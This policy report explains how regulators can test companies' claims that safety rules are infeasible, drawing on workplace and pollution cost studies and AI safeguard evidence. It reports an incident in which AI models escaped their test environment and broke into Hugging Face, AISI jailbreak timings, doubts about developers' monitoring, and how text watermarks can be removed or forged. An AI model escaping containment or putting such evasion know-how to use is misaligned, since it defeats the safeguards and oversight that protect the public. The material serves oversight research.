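| Grain dust (1987), elevators and mills | $41–69 million a year, before savings | Cost unknown; few if any closures |
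| Power presses (1988), manufacturers | $182 million a year in savings, for $49–77 million in costs | Hardly any firm adopted the device |
| Maintenance platforms (1989), tall buildings | Net saving of $1.7 million a year | Between a saving of $0.6 million and a cost of $0.4 million |

In six of the eight cases, the industry had argued that compliance would be unworkable. In five of those six, firms complied without much trouble, and few closed mainly because of the rule. The exception was lead. OSHA's judgements about whether an industry could comply at all held up well. The office rated OSHA right on technical feasibility in seven cases and on economic feasibility in six, with lead "unclear" on both counts. OSHA's cost estimates were much less reliable and could be off by a factor of three.

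Harrington and colleagues searched the literature and consulted more than 50 experts to find rules with both an agency's estimate and a reasonably detailed study of what happened later. They found 25. Most were American environmental and workplace rules, and seven came from California or abroad. They counted an estimate as accurate if the actual figure fell within its stated range of error or, when the agency gave a single figure, within 25% of it. They looked separately at the amount of pollution a rule removed, the cost of removing each unit, and the total cost.

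| Measure | Accurate | Too high | Too low | Could not tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution removed | 10 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Cost per unit | 7 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Total cost | 5 | 12 | 2 | 6 |

The paper's abstract says that six estimates of total cost were too low, but its text and results both give two. Six is the number of unit cost estimates that were too low. The journal version, published in 2000, covers 28 rules and counts 14 estimates of total cost as too high and 3 as too low.

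The difference between total and unit cost matters a good deal to an official. If over- and underestimates were equally likely, a split of at least 12 overestimates to 2 underestimates, as found for total cost, would occur by chance less than once in a hundred times. A split of at least 12 to 6, as found for unit cost, would occur about one time in eight. At the two federal agencies in the sample, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and OSHA, six unit cost estimates were too high and six were too low. The other six overestimates came from the seven state and foreign rules. Under federal rules, then, society "pays less, and it gets less," in the paper's words, because the agencies mostly overestimated how much pollution a rule would remove and hardly overestimated the cost of removing a given amount.

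All these figures test regulators' estimates. Harrington and colleagues left out industry's estimates because firms may overstate costs for strategic reasons, and they faulted an earlier, more optimistic study for mixing the two kinds. OSHA's estimate for cotton dust was three times too high, but this doesn't show that the textile mills exaggerated threefold. The best direct comparison they cite dates from 1980, when the consulting firm Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett compared forecasts of spending on pollution equipment with what firms in each sector later reported. EPA's forecasts ranged from 26% too low to 156% too high, and industry's overestimates were somewhat larger. Harrington and colleagues doubted that such aggregated data could support even a rough comparison. It is reasonable to suspect that firms' estimates run higher than regulators', but there is little evidence on how much higher.

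Firms don't always gain from a high cost estimate. Du Pont held patents on several promising substitutes for CFCs, the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, and may have seen the CFC phase-out as a chance to increase its market share.

### Why the estimates missed

Advocates of regulation prefer to explain overestimated costs by innovation, and in several cases they are right. When EPA first estimated the cost of eliminating CFCs in 1986, nobody could make the refrigerant HFC-134a commercially. From 1991, most new American cars used it in their air conditioning. Sometimes the innovation involves little new technology. When American officials set a limit on residues of the chemical hexachlorobenzene in cattle, they expected farmers to have to destroy at least 17,000 animals. Only three cows died, because the farmers took precautions.

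Agencies often leave a cheaper method out of their cost estimates even when they know about it. The Office of Technology Assessment found that OSHA had discussed low-formaldehyde resins for foundries and modern machinery for textile mills before it issued its rules for those industries. But OSHA based its estimates on ventilation and enclosure, which it could defend in court as proven for the whole industry. Most foundries then bought the resins. The textile mills, already under pressure from foreign competitors, replaced old equipment with machines that were faster and less dusty. Legal tests like the one in *Marshall* encourage agencies to estimate this way, because the method that is easiest to defend in court is seldom the cheapest.

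The baseline, which is the forecast of what would happen without the rule, is sometimes wrong too. OSHA counted too many exposed workers in the textile mills, and its 1972 asbestos rule rested on mistaken assumptions about exposure. In such cases the problem was smaller than estimated, so the rule's costs and benefits were both lower than estimated.

Spending can also fall below estimates because firms do not fully comply. A later study found that the steel industry had spent far less than expected on OSHA's 1976 rule for coke ovens, mainly because many firms had not fully complied. Harrington and colleagues openly count rules like this among the cost overestimates, but readers who see only the totals may credit better engineering for savings that came from poor enforcement. Spending on an AI safety requirement would also be low if developers quietly ignored it.

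Other errors arise during rulemaking. Agencies often soften a rule between proposal and publication, and their economists may not have time to recalculate its cost. One study of twelve rules found cost-saving changes in all of them. Some agencies also estimate the most a rule could cost instead of what it probably will. Corrections tend to raise estimates, because firms complain when they see an estimate below their true costs but have no reason to when it is too high.

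Delays also make it hard to compare estimated costs with actual ones. An industry protests that a rule would be ruinous, the government delays it, and the cost turns out to be modest. Critics then accuse the industry of exaggerating. Harrington and colleagues point out that if the rule had taken effect at once, the cost might well have been close to the original estimate. Firms had used the delay to find alternatives, as they did during the two years it took to develop the CFC rule. A low eventual cost is therefore poor evidence that the original estimate was dishonest, or even mistaken.

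### Simpson's objection

The economist R. David Simpson objected in 2014, on arithmetical grounds, that neither frequent overestimates of cost nor an average ratio of estimated to actual cost above one proves that regulators are biased.

Suppose an agency estimates the costs of two rules, and the ratio of estimated to actual cost is 2 for one and 0.5 for the other. Both estimates are off by a factor of two, in opposite directions, but the mean ratio is 1.25, which looks like a tendency to overestimate by 25%. The mean is skewed because underestimates can only produce ratios between 0 and 1, while overestimates can produce any ratio above 1. The geometric mean, the square root of the two ratios multiplied together, is 1, so it avoids this problem.

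An agency can even underestimate the total cost of its rules when its average ratio suggests that it overestimated. If the agency had estimated $100 million for each rule, the first would have cost $50 million and the second $200 million. The agency would have predicted a total of $200 million, but firms would have paid $250 million.

Counting overestimates has a similar weakness, because it ignores the size of each error. Suppose four rules are each estimated to cost $100 million, and three end up costing $80 million while the fourth costs $160 million. Three of the four estimates were too high, but the estimated total of $400 million was exactly right. An agency whose rules usually cost slightly less than expected and occasionally cost far more can therefore overestimate most of the time without being biased on average. An official who cut every estimate by 20% based on the first three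 rules would expect the fourth to cost $80 million, half of its actual cost.

Despite Simpson's objection, an official can still say that total costs came in below the agency's estimate more often than above it, at least in the rules that researchers have studied. But the counts don't show what percentage to subtract from the next estimate, and the rules in them are not a random sample. Harrington and colleagues found that experts had often been sure there was evidence about a particular rule when there was none. Eight of the 25 rules used economic incentives such as tradable permits, although such rules are a tiny share of all regulation, and the agencies had overestimated the cost of at least seven of them. Permit prices make a rule easier to study afterwards, and economists particularly like permits.

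### When the doubters were right

The lead standard is the most uncomfortable case because it produced the legal test in *Marshall*. OSHA had forecast that two emerging technologies would help smelters of scrap lead reach 50 micrograms per cubic metre: the Bergsoe furnace and hydrometallurgy, which extracts metal with liquids instead of heat. The D.C. Circuit accepted that forecast in 1980. By the mid-1980s the only American smelter with a Bergsoe furnace had gone bankrupt, and in 1994 hydrometallurgy was no closer to use. The Office of Technology Assessment found that most plants were then still above the old limit of 200 micrograms and, at their current pace, would need decades to reach 50.

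It is harder to say whether this shows that the limit was infeasible, because the price of lead collapsed after 1979, EPA imposed expensive rules on the same firms at the same time, and OSHA did not press them hard to comply. Lead in workers' blood did fall considerably, because of respirators, better hygiene and less lead in the wider environment. Analysts still disagree about who was right. Clearly, though, a forecast can survive every legal challenge and still turn out wrong in practice, and the smelters' very low spending does not show that compliance was cheap.

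American railways had a better case over positive train control, a system that automatically slows or stops a train when the driver misses a signal or goes too fast. In 2008, weeks after a head-on collision at Chatsworth in California killed 25 people, Congress required railways to install it by the end of 2015. The railways said they could not finish in time because each needed equipment that would work with every other railway's, as well as regulators' approval for radio spectrum and many thousands of antennas. They were right about the deadline, which Congress moved in October 2015 to the end of 2018, with a possible extension to 2020. The Federal Railroad Administration announced completion in the last days of 2020.

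The railways' claim was about how long train control would take, not whether it could work, and the system now runs on more than 57,000 miles of route. They were right about the schedule, but the delay still did harm. In May 2015 a train derailed at speed in Philadelphia, on a curve where a working system would have slowed it down, and eight people were killed. An official who accepts a claim like this one still has to ask what firms can do in the meantime and which parts of the network they could finish first.

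The mandate for cellulosic biofuel failed more completely. This fuel is made from the woody parts of plants, such as stalks and wood chips, which are much harder to turn into liquid than maize. In 2007 Congress required 100 million gallons for 2010, rising to 16 billion for 2022. Chemists could already make the fuel, but nobody was producing it commercially at anything like that scale. EPA could lower the targets to match expected production, and it cut the first ones to a few million gallons a year, but producers delivered no qualifying fuel in 2010 or 2011. For 2022 EPA set the requirement at 630 million gallons, about 4% of the original figure, and gas from landfills and similar sources made up nearly all of the supply.

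Refiners had to buy credits to cover fuel that did not exist, and they challenged EPA's numbers. In 2013 the D.C. Circuit threw out the 2012 target because the agency had let its wish to encourage the industry influence what should have been a neutral forecast. The mandate was also oddly designed, because refiners could do little to make other companies' factories succeed, whereas the makers of vinyl chloride ran the plants that had to change. A technology-forcing rule, which demands performance that no firm has yet achieved, works by giving firms a reason to innovate, so it can do little if the firms that pay are unable to innovate themselves.

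### How far to discount a new claim

Officials should discount predictions that a rule will close an industry most heavily, because these have the worst record. They were nearly always wrong in the cases that the Office of Technology Assessment studied, and in the vinyl chloride dispute the largest figures assumed the closure they were supposed to demonstrate. A developer that predicts it will have to leave a market should have to show how the requirement would force it out.

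Officials should consider a wide range around a cost estimate rather than apply a standard discount. In the three cases where the office could compare estimated and actual spending and the industry had complied, the estimate was about two, three and four times the eventual cost, but for the hospitals it was slightly too low. If a developer estimates $40 million, an official might reasonably examine what would follow if the true cost were $10 million or $50 million, but has no grounds for simply assuming $10 million. If the requirement is worth having even at $50 million, the dispute about the estimate hardly matters.

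Claims about how long work will take are more credible when the work depends on people the firm doesn't control, as the railways' work did. Claims that a technique does not yet work at the necessary scale deserve the most weight, unless someone can point to a version already in use. That was the main practical difference between vinyl chloride, where other firms already had the coatings and solvents, and cellulosic fuel, where there was no working industry to copy.

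None of the rules in these studies concerned AI, which differs from the regulated industries in ways that could make overestimates either larger or smaller. Software is quick to change and almost free to copy. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 was in service within nineteen days, while vinyl chloride producers needed 18 months to respond, which people then considered remarkably fast. If unforeseen innovation is the main reason that estimates exceed actual costs, estimates for AI safeguards could exceed them by even more.

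A flange sealed to contain vinyl chloride, however, stays sealed until it wears out, while people who want to misuse a model keep searching for ways around its safeguards, so a developer may have to pay for the same protection repeatedly. A cost study carried out a year after a rule took effect would miss much of that spending. Some of the cheapest successes in industry were also by-products of investments that firms wanted to make anyway, such as faster textile machines. A few AI safeguards have a similar side benefit. For example, the tool that Anthropic built to read its model's activations also led it to faulty training data. A filter that refuses harmless requests instead makes a model less useful, and a survey of developers' spending would miss the part of that loss that falls on users.

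Compliance is also harder to observe for AI safeguards. An inspector can measure the gas in a factory's air with a meter, but no comparable instrument shows how often a safeguard fails against attackers nobody has encountered yet. Even the coke oven case could be mistaken for an estimating error until someone studied it closely, so officials should be slow to conclude from low spending that an AI safeguard was cheap.

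## Collecting evidence from developers and comparing them

OSHA's best evidence on vinyl chloride came from readings Goodrich took in its own plants. Officials checking a developer's claim that a safety technique is infeasible are similarly dependent on the developer, which holds most of the measurements they need. They have to obtain those measurements and then decide whether one company's results are evidence about the others.

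### What to ask for

| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Test results, item by item | Whether the safeguard already meets the threshold | The developer chose the tests |
| Failed attempts | Whether the obstacle is fundamental or the work simply stopped | A half-hearted attempt looks like a hard problem |
| Computing records | The inference overhead, and how much effort went into the safeguard | Early versions are usually wasteful |
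| Internal cost estimates | What the firm expected to pay | Estimates from the middle of a dispute may be slanted |
| Access to the model with the safeguard on and off | What the safeguard itself contributes | The test version may differ from the product |
| Operating records | Whether the safeguard keeps working in daily use | They omit faults that nobody noticed |

Officials should ask for individual test results because outsiders can't see mistakes from a summary alone. METR (2026), a Californian non-profit that tests advanced AI models, found such a mistake when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, citing a survey of how people inside the company used the model. Its summary of the survey had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought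 the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to show much about the overall risk. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but it accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests. Officials who find a flaw in a developer's evidence should therefore look for more evidence before they reject the claim, since it may still be right.

Failed attempts are most informative in sequence. Suppose a rule allows a classifier to block at most 1 in 1,000 harmless biology questions, and a developer's four successive versions blocked 30, 12, 6 and 4 per 1,000. Each version removed a smaller share of the remaining errors than the one before, so nobody can be sure that a fifth or sixth would reach 1. It would also help to know how many people built the last version and how long they took. If two engineers built it in a month, the developer has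 hardly tested what is achievable, but if thirty people spent half a year on it, the developer's claim that it can't meet the rule is much stronger.

Computing records help with the same question. Logs from the machines that serve customers show the safeguard's inference overhead, and logs from the research machines show how much computing the firm used trying to make it work. Cost estimates are most useful if engineers wrote them for their own managers before anybody proposed a rule. Competition authorities read merging companies' internal papers for much the same reason.

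Testing a model with and without a safeguard shows how much the safeguard adds. Suppose a model with a filter answers 40 of 1,000 harmful requests. With the filter off it answers 400, because its training already makes it refuse the other 600. The filter therefore stops only 360 of the 960 requests that go unanswered when it is on. Developers will prefer to report the larger number if they want to advertise their safeguards, and the smaller if they want to show that the filter isn't worth its cost. Officials should repeat the comparison with harmless requests to see how many false refusals the filter causes.

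Tests before release can't show whether a safeguard stays in place afterwards. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document of that name, describes an eleven-month gap in one of the company's classifiers. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, and revised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons because of it. An official could find such a gap by comparing the number of requests in the classifier's logs with the number it should have screened.

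### What officials can compel

The EU has the strongest legal powers, but its legislators designed them to enforce existing duties, not to research new ones. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission request the documents that the Act already obliges a provider to keep, and anything else "necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". The Commission can therefore ask why a safeguard that the Act requires falls short. It is less clear whether it can demand cost estimates for a safeguard that no current rule requires. This limit may matter little for the most capable models, because their providers must assess and reduce large-scale risks, a duty that covers many possible safeguards. The Commission can also fine providers for incomplete or misleading answers, which makes it risky for them to exaggerate in a formal reply.

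The AI Office can also test a model itself under the European Commission's *Article 92*. The regulation setting the rules for such tests, including technical access, the choice of experts and the protection of confidential information, entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests two weeks later.

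Officials also have to know that there is something to ask about. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The Commission now runs a confidential channel through which whistleblowers who work with AI providers could also report experiments that a company left out of its reply.

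American state laws give officials less information. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the laws as of January 2026. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require large developers to send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every quarter. Developers must report serious incidents within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York. New York also requires developers to register, and California protects employees who report problems. Neither state receives the underlying test data, and neither law provides for independent verification. An official could use the summaries to spot when a developer's claim that a technique is infeasible contradicts what it told the state, but not to determine whether a classifier can block 95% of attacks.

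The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill before the US Congress, would let federal regulators request code, data and model weights. Kwon and Casper point out that regulators would already need to know which companies to investigate, the same difficulty Benifei complained about.

The US government currently gets its best access through agreements with developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements between CAISSI, then called CAISI, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, and government experts can test them in classified settings. If CAISSI also receives the normal version, it can compare a model with its safeguards on and off, which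 neither state law provides for. The announcement covers testing, research and information-sharing but doesn't mention cost estimates or failed attempts.

| Arrangement | What officials can obtain | Can a developer refuse? | Main gap for judging feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | Documents, answers, model access, source code | Not lawfully | The request must concern compliance or a large-scale risk |
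| California's SB 53 | Risk summaries and incident reports | Not lawfully | No underlying test data |
| New York's RAISE Act | Risk summaries, incident reports, a register of developers | Not lawfully | No underlying test data |
| CAISSI agreements | Models before release, often without safeguards | Yes | No right to costs or failed attempts |

Voluntary access can be quicker and deeper than access compelled by law, since engineers who want to help will explain things officials would not have known to request. But a developer is least likely to volunteer evidence when a costly requirement depends on it. The AI Act allows both approaches, because the AI Office may start a structured dialogue with a provider before the Commission sends a formal request.

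### What private evidence changed

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the case for this rating on behalf of METR, using the internal version of the report, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

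The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. After reading them, the reviewers thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Officials who read only the public version might have required every developer to monitor its models as well as Anthropic appeared to, a standard that Anthropic itself perhaps did not meet. In this case, the confidential documents would have supported a claim that the standard was infeasible, although people usually expect such documents to show that claims of infeasibility are exaggerated.

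The review covered only the examples Anthropic had chosen to include in its report, because Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on that report. Anthropic could also have vetoed or redacted the review, but it did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments.

METR got much more access for its next project, on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that from 15 October, six METR staff had almost the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, and that the company gave up any veto over publication of their risk analysis. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's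 early warning threshold.

The public and private versions differed only slightly in their numbers, but the difference matters. The public report described the speed-up of Anthropic's research as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. "Not yet by a factor of 2" would be true of both 1.97 and 1.2, but a firm at 1.2 would be much further from the threshold. An official who hears that a safeguard "does not yet meet" a standard should therefore ask for the estimate and its range.

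Readers still can't check most of this for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could say when redactions affected its conclusions and describe some of what was missing. Anthropic's reason is respectable, but a government without access has to trust METR's reading of the evidence, which METR says often had several plausible interpretations. A public authority that can keep trade secrets confidential would do better to read the material itself.

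*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. CAISI's agreements have the same weakness. But voluntary access has so far produced findings unwelcome to the company, and these are better evidence of the value of access than the terms alone.

### Three ways to use the best performer

Governments can check a developer's claim that a safeguard is infeasible by looking at the best performer, the firm that already does best on that safety measure. If that firm uses the safeguard, it is technically feasible, but this doesn't show whether other developers could use it too, or at what cost. Governments have written this kind of comparison into law at least three times, for factories and household products.

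The US Clean Air Act uses comparisons between industrial plants to regulate toxic air pollution. Since 1990, it has required the EPA to set limits for each category of plant.

1. It groups similar plants together, and may divide them further by size or type.
2. It collects emissions measurements, which it can compel the plants to provide.
3. It ranks the plants and averages the emissions of the best 12% of those for which it has data. This average is the floor, the weakest standard that EPA may set for existing plants.
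4. It considers whether to demand more than the floor, taking cost and energy use into account.

In a category of 50 plants, the best 12% are six plants. If they emitted 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 7 units of a pollutant for each tonne of product, the average would be 4, and two of the six would exceed it. EPA therefore allows for normal variation in the readings, which raises the limit somewhat. For a category with fewer than 30 plants, EPA uses the best five, and any new plant has to match the best-controlled similar one. EPA can't use cost as a reason to weaken the floor. Existing plants normally get up to three years to comply.

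Japan's Top Runner programme, which began in 1999, covers the energy efficiency of products such as refrigerators, air conditioners and cars. A committee that advises the government finds the most efficient model on sale, estimates how much further the technology will improve, and sets a target for a date usually three to ten years away. By then, the average efficiency of all the units a manufacturer sells must reach the target, so a firm can keep selling an inefficient refrigerator if it sells enough efficient ones. If a firm falls short, the government relies mainly on advice and publicity, and can follow up with orders and small fines.

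Officials expected refrigerators to become about 30% more efficient between 1998 and 2004, but they improved by 55%. Officials expected a 66% improvement in air conditioners between 1997 and 2004, and the result was 68%. Competition may have driven firms well past the refrigerator target, or the target may have been too easy. The second explanation is hard to rule out because the committee gets much of its information from manufacturers.

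The EU's system for industrial pollution depends more on negotiation. A European Commission bureau in Seville convenes a working group for each industry, with members from national governments, companies and environmental organisations. The group agrees what to measure, sends questionnaires to plants, and compares their emissions with the techniques they use. The bureau then drafts a reference document on the best available techniques. After comments and a final meeting, national governments vote on the document's conclusions, which include the range of emissions that a plant using those techniques should achieve. Once the Commission adopts the conclusions, authorities have four years to update the permits of existing plants to match.

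A technique counts as "available" only if firms in that industry could use it at full scale on viable terms. An authority can still grant a weaker limit to a plant whose location or technical characteristics would make the cost disproportionate to the benefit. The process is thorough but slow. The review for large power plants started in 2011, and the Commission adopted the conclusions in 2017. On that timetable, a reference document on AI classifiers would describe models no longer in use.

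### How well different developers protect their models

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has the data that come closest to such a ranking. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) draws on two years of research on more than 30 advanced systems. AISI's red team measured how long an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak that worked about as well as having no safeguards.

The best-known result comes from comparing two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the earlier one, which got answers to 98% of harmful biology requests. Getting past the later one's safeguards took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new, complex attack that succeeded 89% of the time.

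Progress was uneven, however. An expert making the same kind of biological request needed 30 minutes to jailbreak one recent model and more than ten times as long to jailbreak another from a different provider. A single model withstood attacks for five hours on biological misuse but only 10 minutes on another subject. AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested.

AISI judged that the systems differed in protection mostly because of how much effort and money each developer had put into its defences. Models' scores on a standard science test explained only about a tenth of the variation in the success rate of a set of attacks (R² = 0.097). A developer whose model falls to a 30-minute attack will therefore find it hard to argue that stronger protection is technically impossible, though it may still argue that it can't afford the work.

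These numbers can support only a modest requirement. Each is based on one or two systems, and a different expert might have been luckier. AISI did not name the developers and said that it did not intend to compare them, so another government can't tell from the report whom to ask about the stronger defences. The best performer made the attack much slower but did not prevent it, and the attack still took only seven hours.

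More recently, Anthropic reported that thousands of hours of red-teaming found no universal jailbreak in Fable 5 before its 2026 launch. That figure is the total of several teams' unsuccessful hours, whereas AISI's is the time one expert took to succeed, so their ratio would be meaningless. Anthropic's figure still suggests that the best performer has moved well beyond seven hours, and that a standard based on the December 2025 results would already be out of date.

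The three older schemes would turn such results into quite different requirements.

| Scheme | Where cost matters | Equivalent rule for universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act | Only in going beyond the floor | Every model must resist for as long as the five best-protected models do on average |
| Top Runner | In choosing the target and date | Every developer's average must match today's most resistant model by a set date |
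| EU reference documents | In deciding which techniques are available, and in exceptions | Developers must achieve the range of resistance that accepted techniques provide |

The American formula works poorly with so few developers. If an expert could break the five best-protected models in 7, 5, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 hours, the average would be 2.8 hours, and the best group would include two models that the expert could break in half an hour. Top Runner's sales-weighted average would be worse, because somebody looking for help with a weapon can choose the developer's least protected model. For safeguards against misuse, officials would need to set a minimum for each model. Top Runner's target and deadline are still useful, because they give slower developers time to catch up.

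Any of these rules would require developers to take the same test, and at present they mostly don't. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make structured, standardised safety claims that an outsider could cleanly verify or falsify. METR partly addressed this in a pilot, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), by assessing the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same month. Officials could test a safeguard in the same way by giving each developer the same unpublished requests, definition of a false refusal and deadline.

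### When the comparison fails

A leader may have an advantage that others can't copy. Some American brick kilns had low emissions partly because of the clay they used. EPA wanted to disregard that effect when it set the floor, because other kilns could not easily change their clay. In *Sierra Club v. EPA* (2007), the D.C. Circuit ruled that EPA could not do this, because the statute refers to what the best plants achieve, not how they achieve it. Japanese officials had more freedom, and they left hybrid cars out when they chose the best performers for the 2015 fuel economy targets, since hybrids were still a special technology with a small market share.

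For AI, the clearest difference of this kind is between closed and open-weight models. Anybody can download an open model's weights, cheaply remove its trained refusals and switch off any filter. AISI needed 20 minutes to jailbreak an open-weight model, compared with five hours for a well-defended closed one. So a classifier that protects a closed model isn't evidence that an open model's developer could achieve the same protection. Officials could put the two in separate categories, as EPA does with different types of plant. But a weaker standard for open models would give attackers an obvious alternative, so the decision isn't purely technical.

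Other advantages are easier to transfer. A leading developer may have better training data for its classifier, or engineers who know which designs fail, and it may keep the data and knowledge secret for commercial reasons. Congress addressed a version of this problem in the Clean Air Act, which lets a court order a patent holder to license a technology that other firms need to comply. Patent licensing helps less with AI safeguards because the useful knowledge is often a trade secret. If the leader won't share it and no supplier sells an equivalent, a rival can truthfully say that it needs more time.

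Officials can also set an impossible standard by combining the best results from different firms. EPA calculates the floor for each pollutant separately, so the best plants for mercury may not be the best for acid gases, and critics have complained that no existing plant meets all the limits. The risk is greater for AI safeguards because blocking more attacks tends to mean refusing more harmless requests. If one developer blocks 99% of attacks and another wrongly refuses only 1 harmless request in 10,000, neither has shown that a single classifier can do both. The benchmark should be one firm's complete results at a single setting.

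Comparing developers also fails when all of them neglect a safeguard, because even the best will set a very low standard, and each has some reason to keep it low. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four main American car makers and their trade association, alleging that they had agreed since the 1950s not to compete in developing pollution controls. The defendants settled without admitting the allegation. A regulator that compared only those companies would have found that none was far ahead, and might have taken this as a sign that better controls were technically difficult.

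In 1964, car makers told California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. The state had looked to independent suppliers, and that June officials approved four of their devices. Under state law, this approval made controls compulsory on the 1966 models. By August, the car makers had announced that they could meet the standard on those models with their own engine changes.

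## Commissioning outside experts and public trials

California's officials could check the car makers' claim because independent suppliers had already built the devices. Where no such supplier exists, officials can pay outside experts to assess a technique, or run a public trial in which firms submit products for testing. Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content so that software can recognise it, as far as this is technically feasible. The EU commissioned experts to assess what was feasible.

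### Doubts about marking

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's scientific service, raised the first doubts in *Generative AI Transparency*, a 2024 policy brief that compared four techniques for identifying AI-generated content: metadata attached to a file, watermarks hidden in the content, fingerprints that a provider stores for later comparison, and classifiers trained to recognise AI output. A good technique had to identify content reliably, preserve its quality, survive ordinary changes such as brightening an image, and withstand deliberate tampering. None of the four did all of this well enough for text, audio, images or video. The JRC recommended combining them, and warned that removing a mark from an open-source model's output can be as simple as deleting one line of the model's code.

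In July 2024, Lisinska and Castro went further in *The AI Act’s AI Watermarking Requirement Is a Misstep*, writing that reliable watermarking of text "may not even be possible". They argued that the Act's requirements conflict with each other. A watermark that survives editing usually has to change the output more, which lowers the output's quality, and one developer's software may not recognise another's watermark. They wanted the AI Office to enforce watermarking only for types of media where the technology is "provably secure and robust".

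Lisinska and Castro wrote for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation takes money from technology companies, so their argument needs checking. Much of it holds up, but proof of security is a high standard, close to the demands for perfection that make other claims of infeasibility easy to defend. Google had announced two months earlier that it would watermark text from its Gemini app, so the open question was how reliable such a watermark could be.

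### How to hide a mark in text

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and then picks one, partly at random. The best-known kind of watermark influences that choice.

1. A secret key, combined with the last few tokens, splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The split looks random to anyone without the key.
2. The software makes green tokens somewhat more likely. The model can still use a red one when the sentence needs it.
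3. The software makes a new split for the next token, and so on to the end of the text.

Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can recreate the lists and count the green tokens. A detector doesn't need to run the model. If the lists are equal in size and a human wrote the text, about half the tokens should be green by chance. For a text of T tokens, of which G are green, the detector calculates

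z = (G − T/2) / (√T / 2)

which measures how far the count is above what chance would produce. Puccetti (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, gives an example with two passages about turtles. The watermarked one had 72 green tokens out of 100, so z was 4.4, a result that chance alone would produce about five times in a million. The other had 51 out of 91, and its z of 1.15 is unremarkable. The detector flagged only texts above 4.

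Short texts are hard to judge because z grows with the square root of the length. A 25-token passage with the same 72% share of green tokens has a z of only 2.2. At that share, an average passage needs about 28 tokens to reach a threshold that wrongly flags 1 human text in 100, and about 117 tokens if the limit is 1 in a million. The watermark also has less effect on computer code and factual answers, because the model has fewer words to choose from. If only 60% of the tokens are green, an average passage needs 400 tokens to reach a z of 4.

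Google's version, SynthID-Text, uses several lists at once. With three lists, the model draws eight candidate tokens, and each list in turn eliminates half of the remaining tokens until one is left. A detector can check the text against all three lists, which makes the watermark harder to lose.

Somebody who rewrites enough of the text will remove the watermark. If the watermark is strong enough to survive light editing, an attacker can change a few words to make a harmless answer defamatory, and the detector will still attribute the text to the provider. Puccetti considers resisting removal and preventing this kind of forgery inherently opposed aims.

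### The Commission's three studies

The European Commission paid for three studies, one on text, one on audio, and one on images and video, to inform a code of practice on marking AI-generated content. *Three studies on technical solutions to mark and detect AI-generated content* (2026) describes their purpose as providing "a solid technical evidence base".

Serra, Araz and colleagues (2026) wrote the audio study, *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-generated Audio Content*. They reviewed the literature, interviewed more than a dozen specialists and circulated an open questionnaire. They presented a draft at a Commission workshop in September 2025 and revised it after comments from researchers, companies and officials. No single technology met all the Act's requirements, so they advised combining signed metadata, a watermark, and forensic tools for unmarked content.

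Puccetti, a researcher at Italy's National Research Council, reached much the same conclusion about text after assessing five methods.

| Method | How it works | Main weakness | Computing cost, as Puccetti rated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarking | Favours certain tokens during generation | Heavy rewriting removes it | Limited |
| Structural marking | Builds a pattern into the model's weights | Gives a weaker signal, so it needs longer texts | Moderate |
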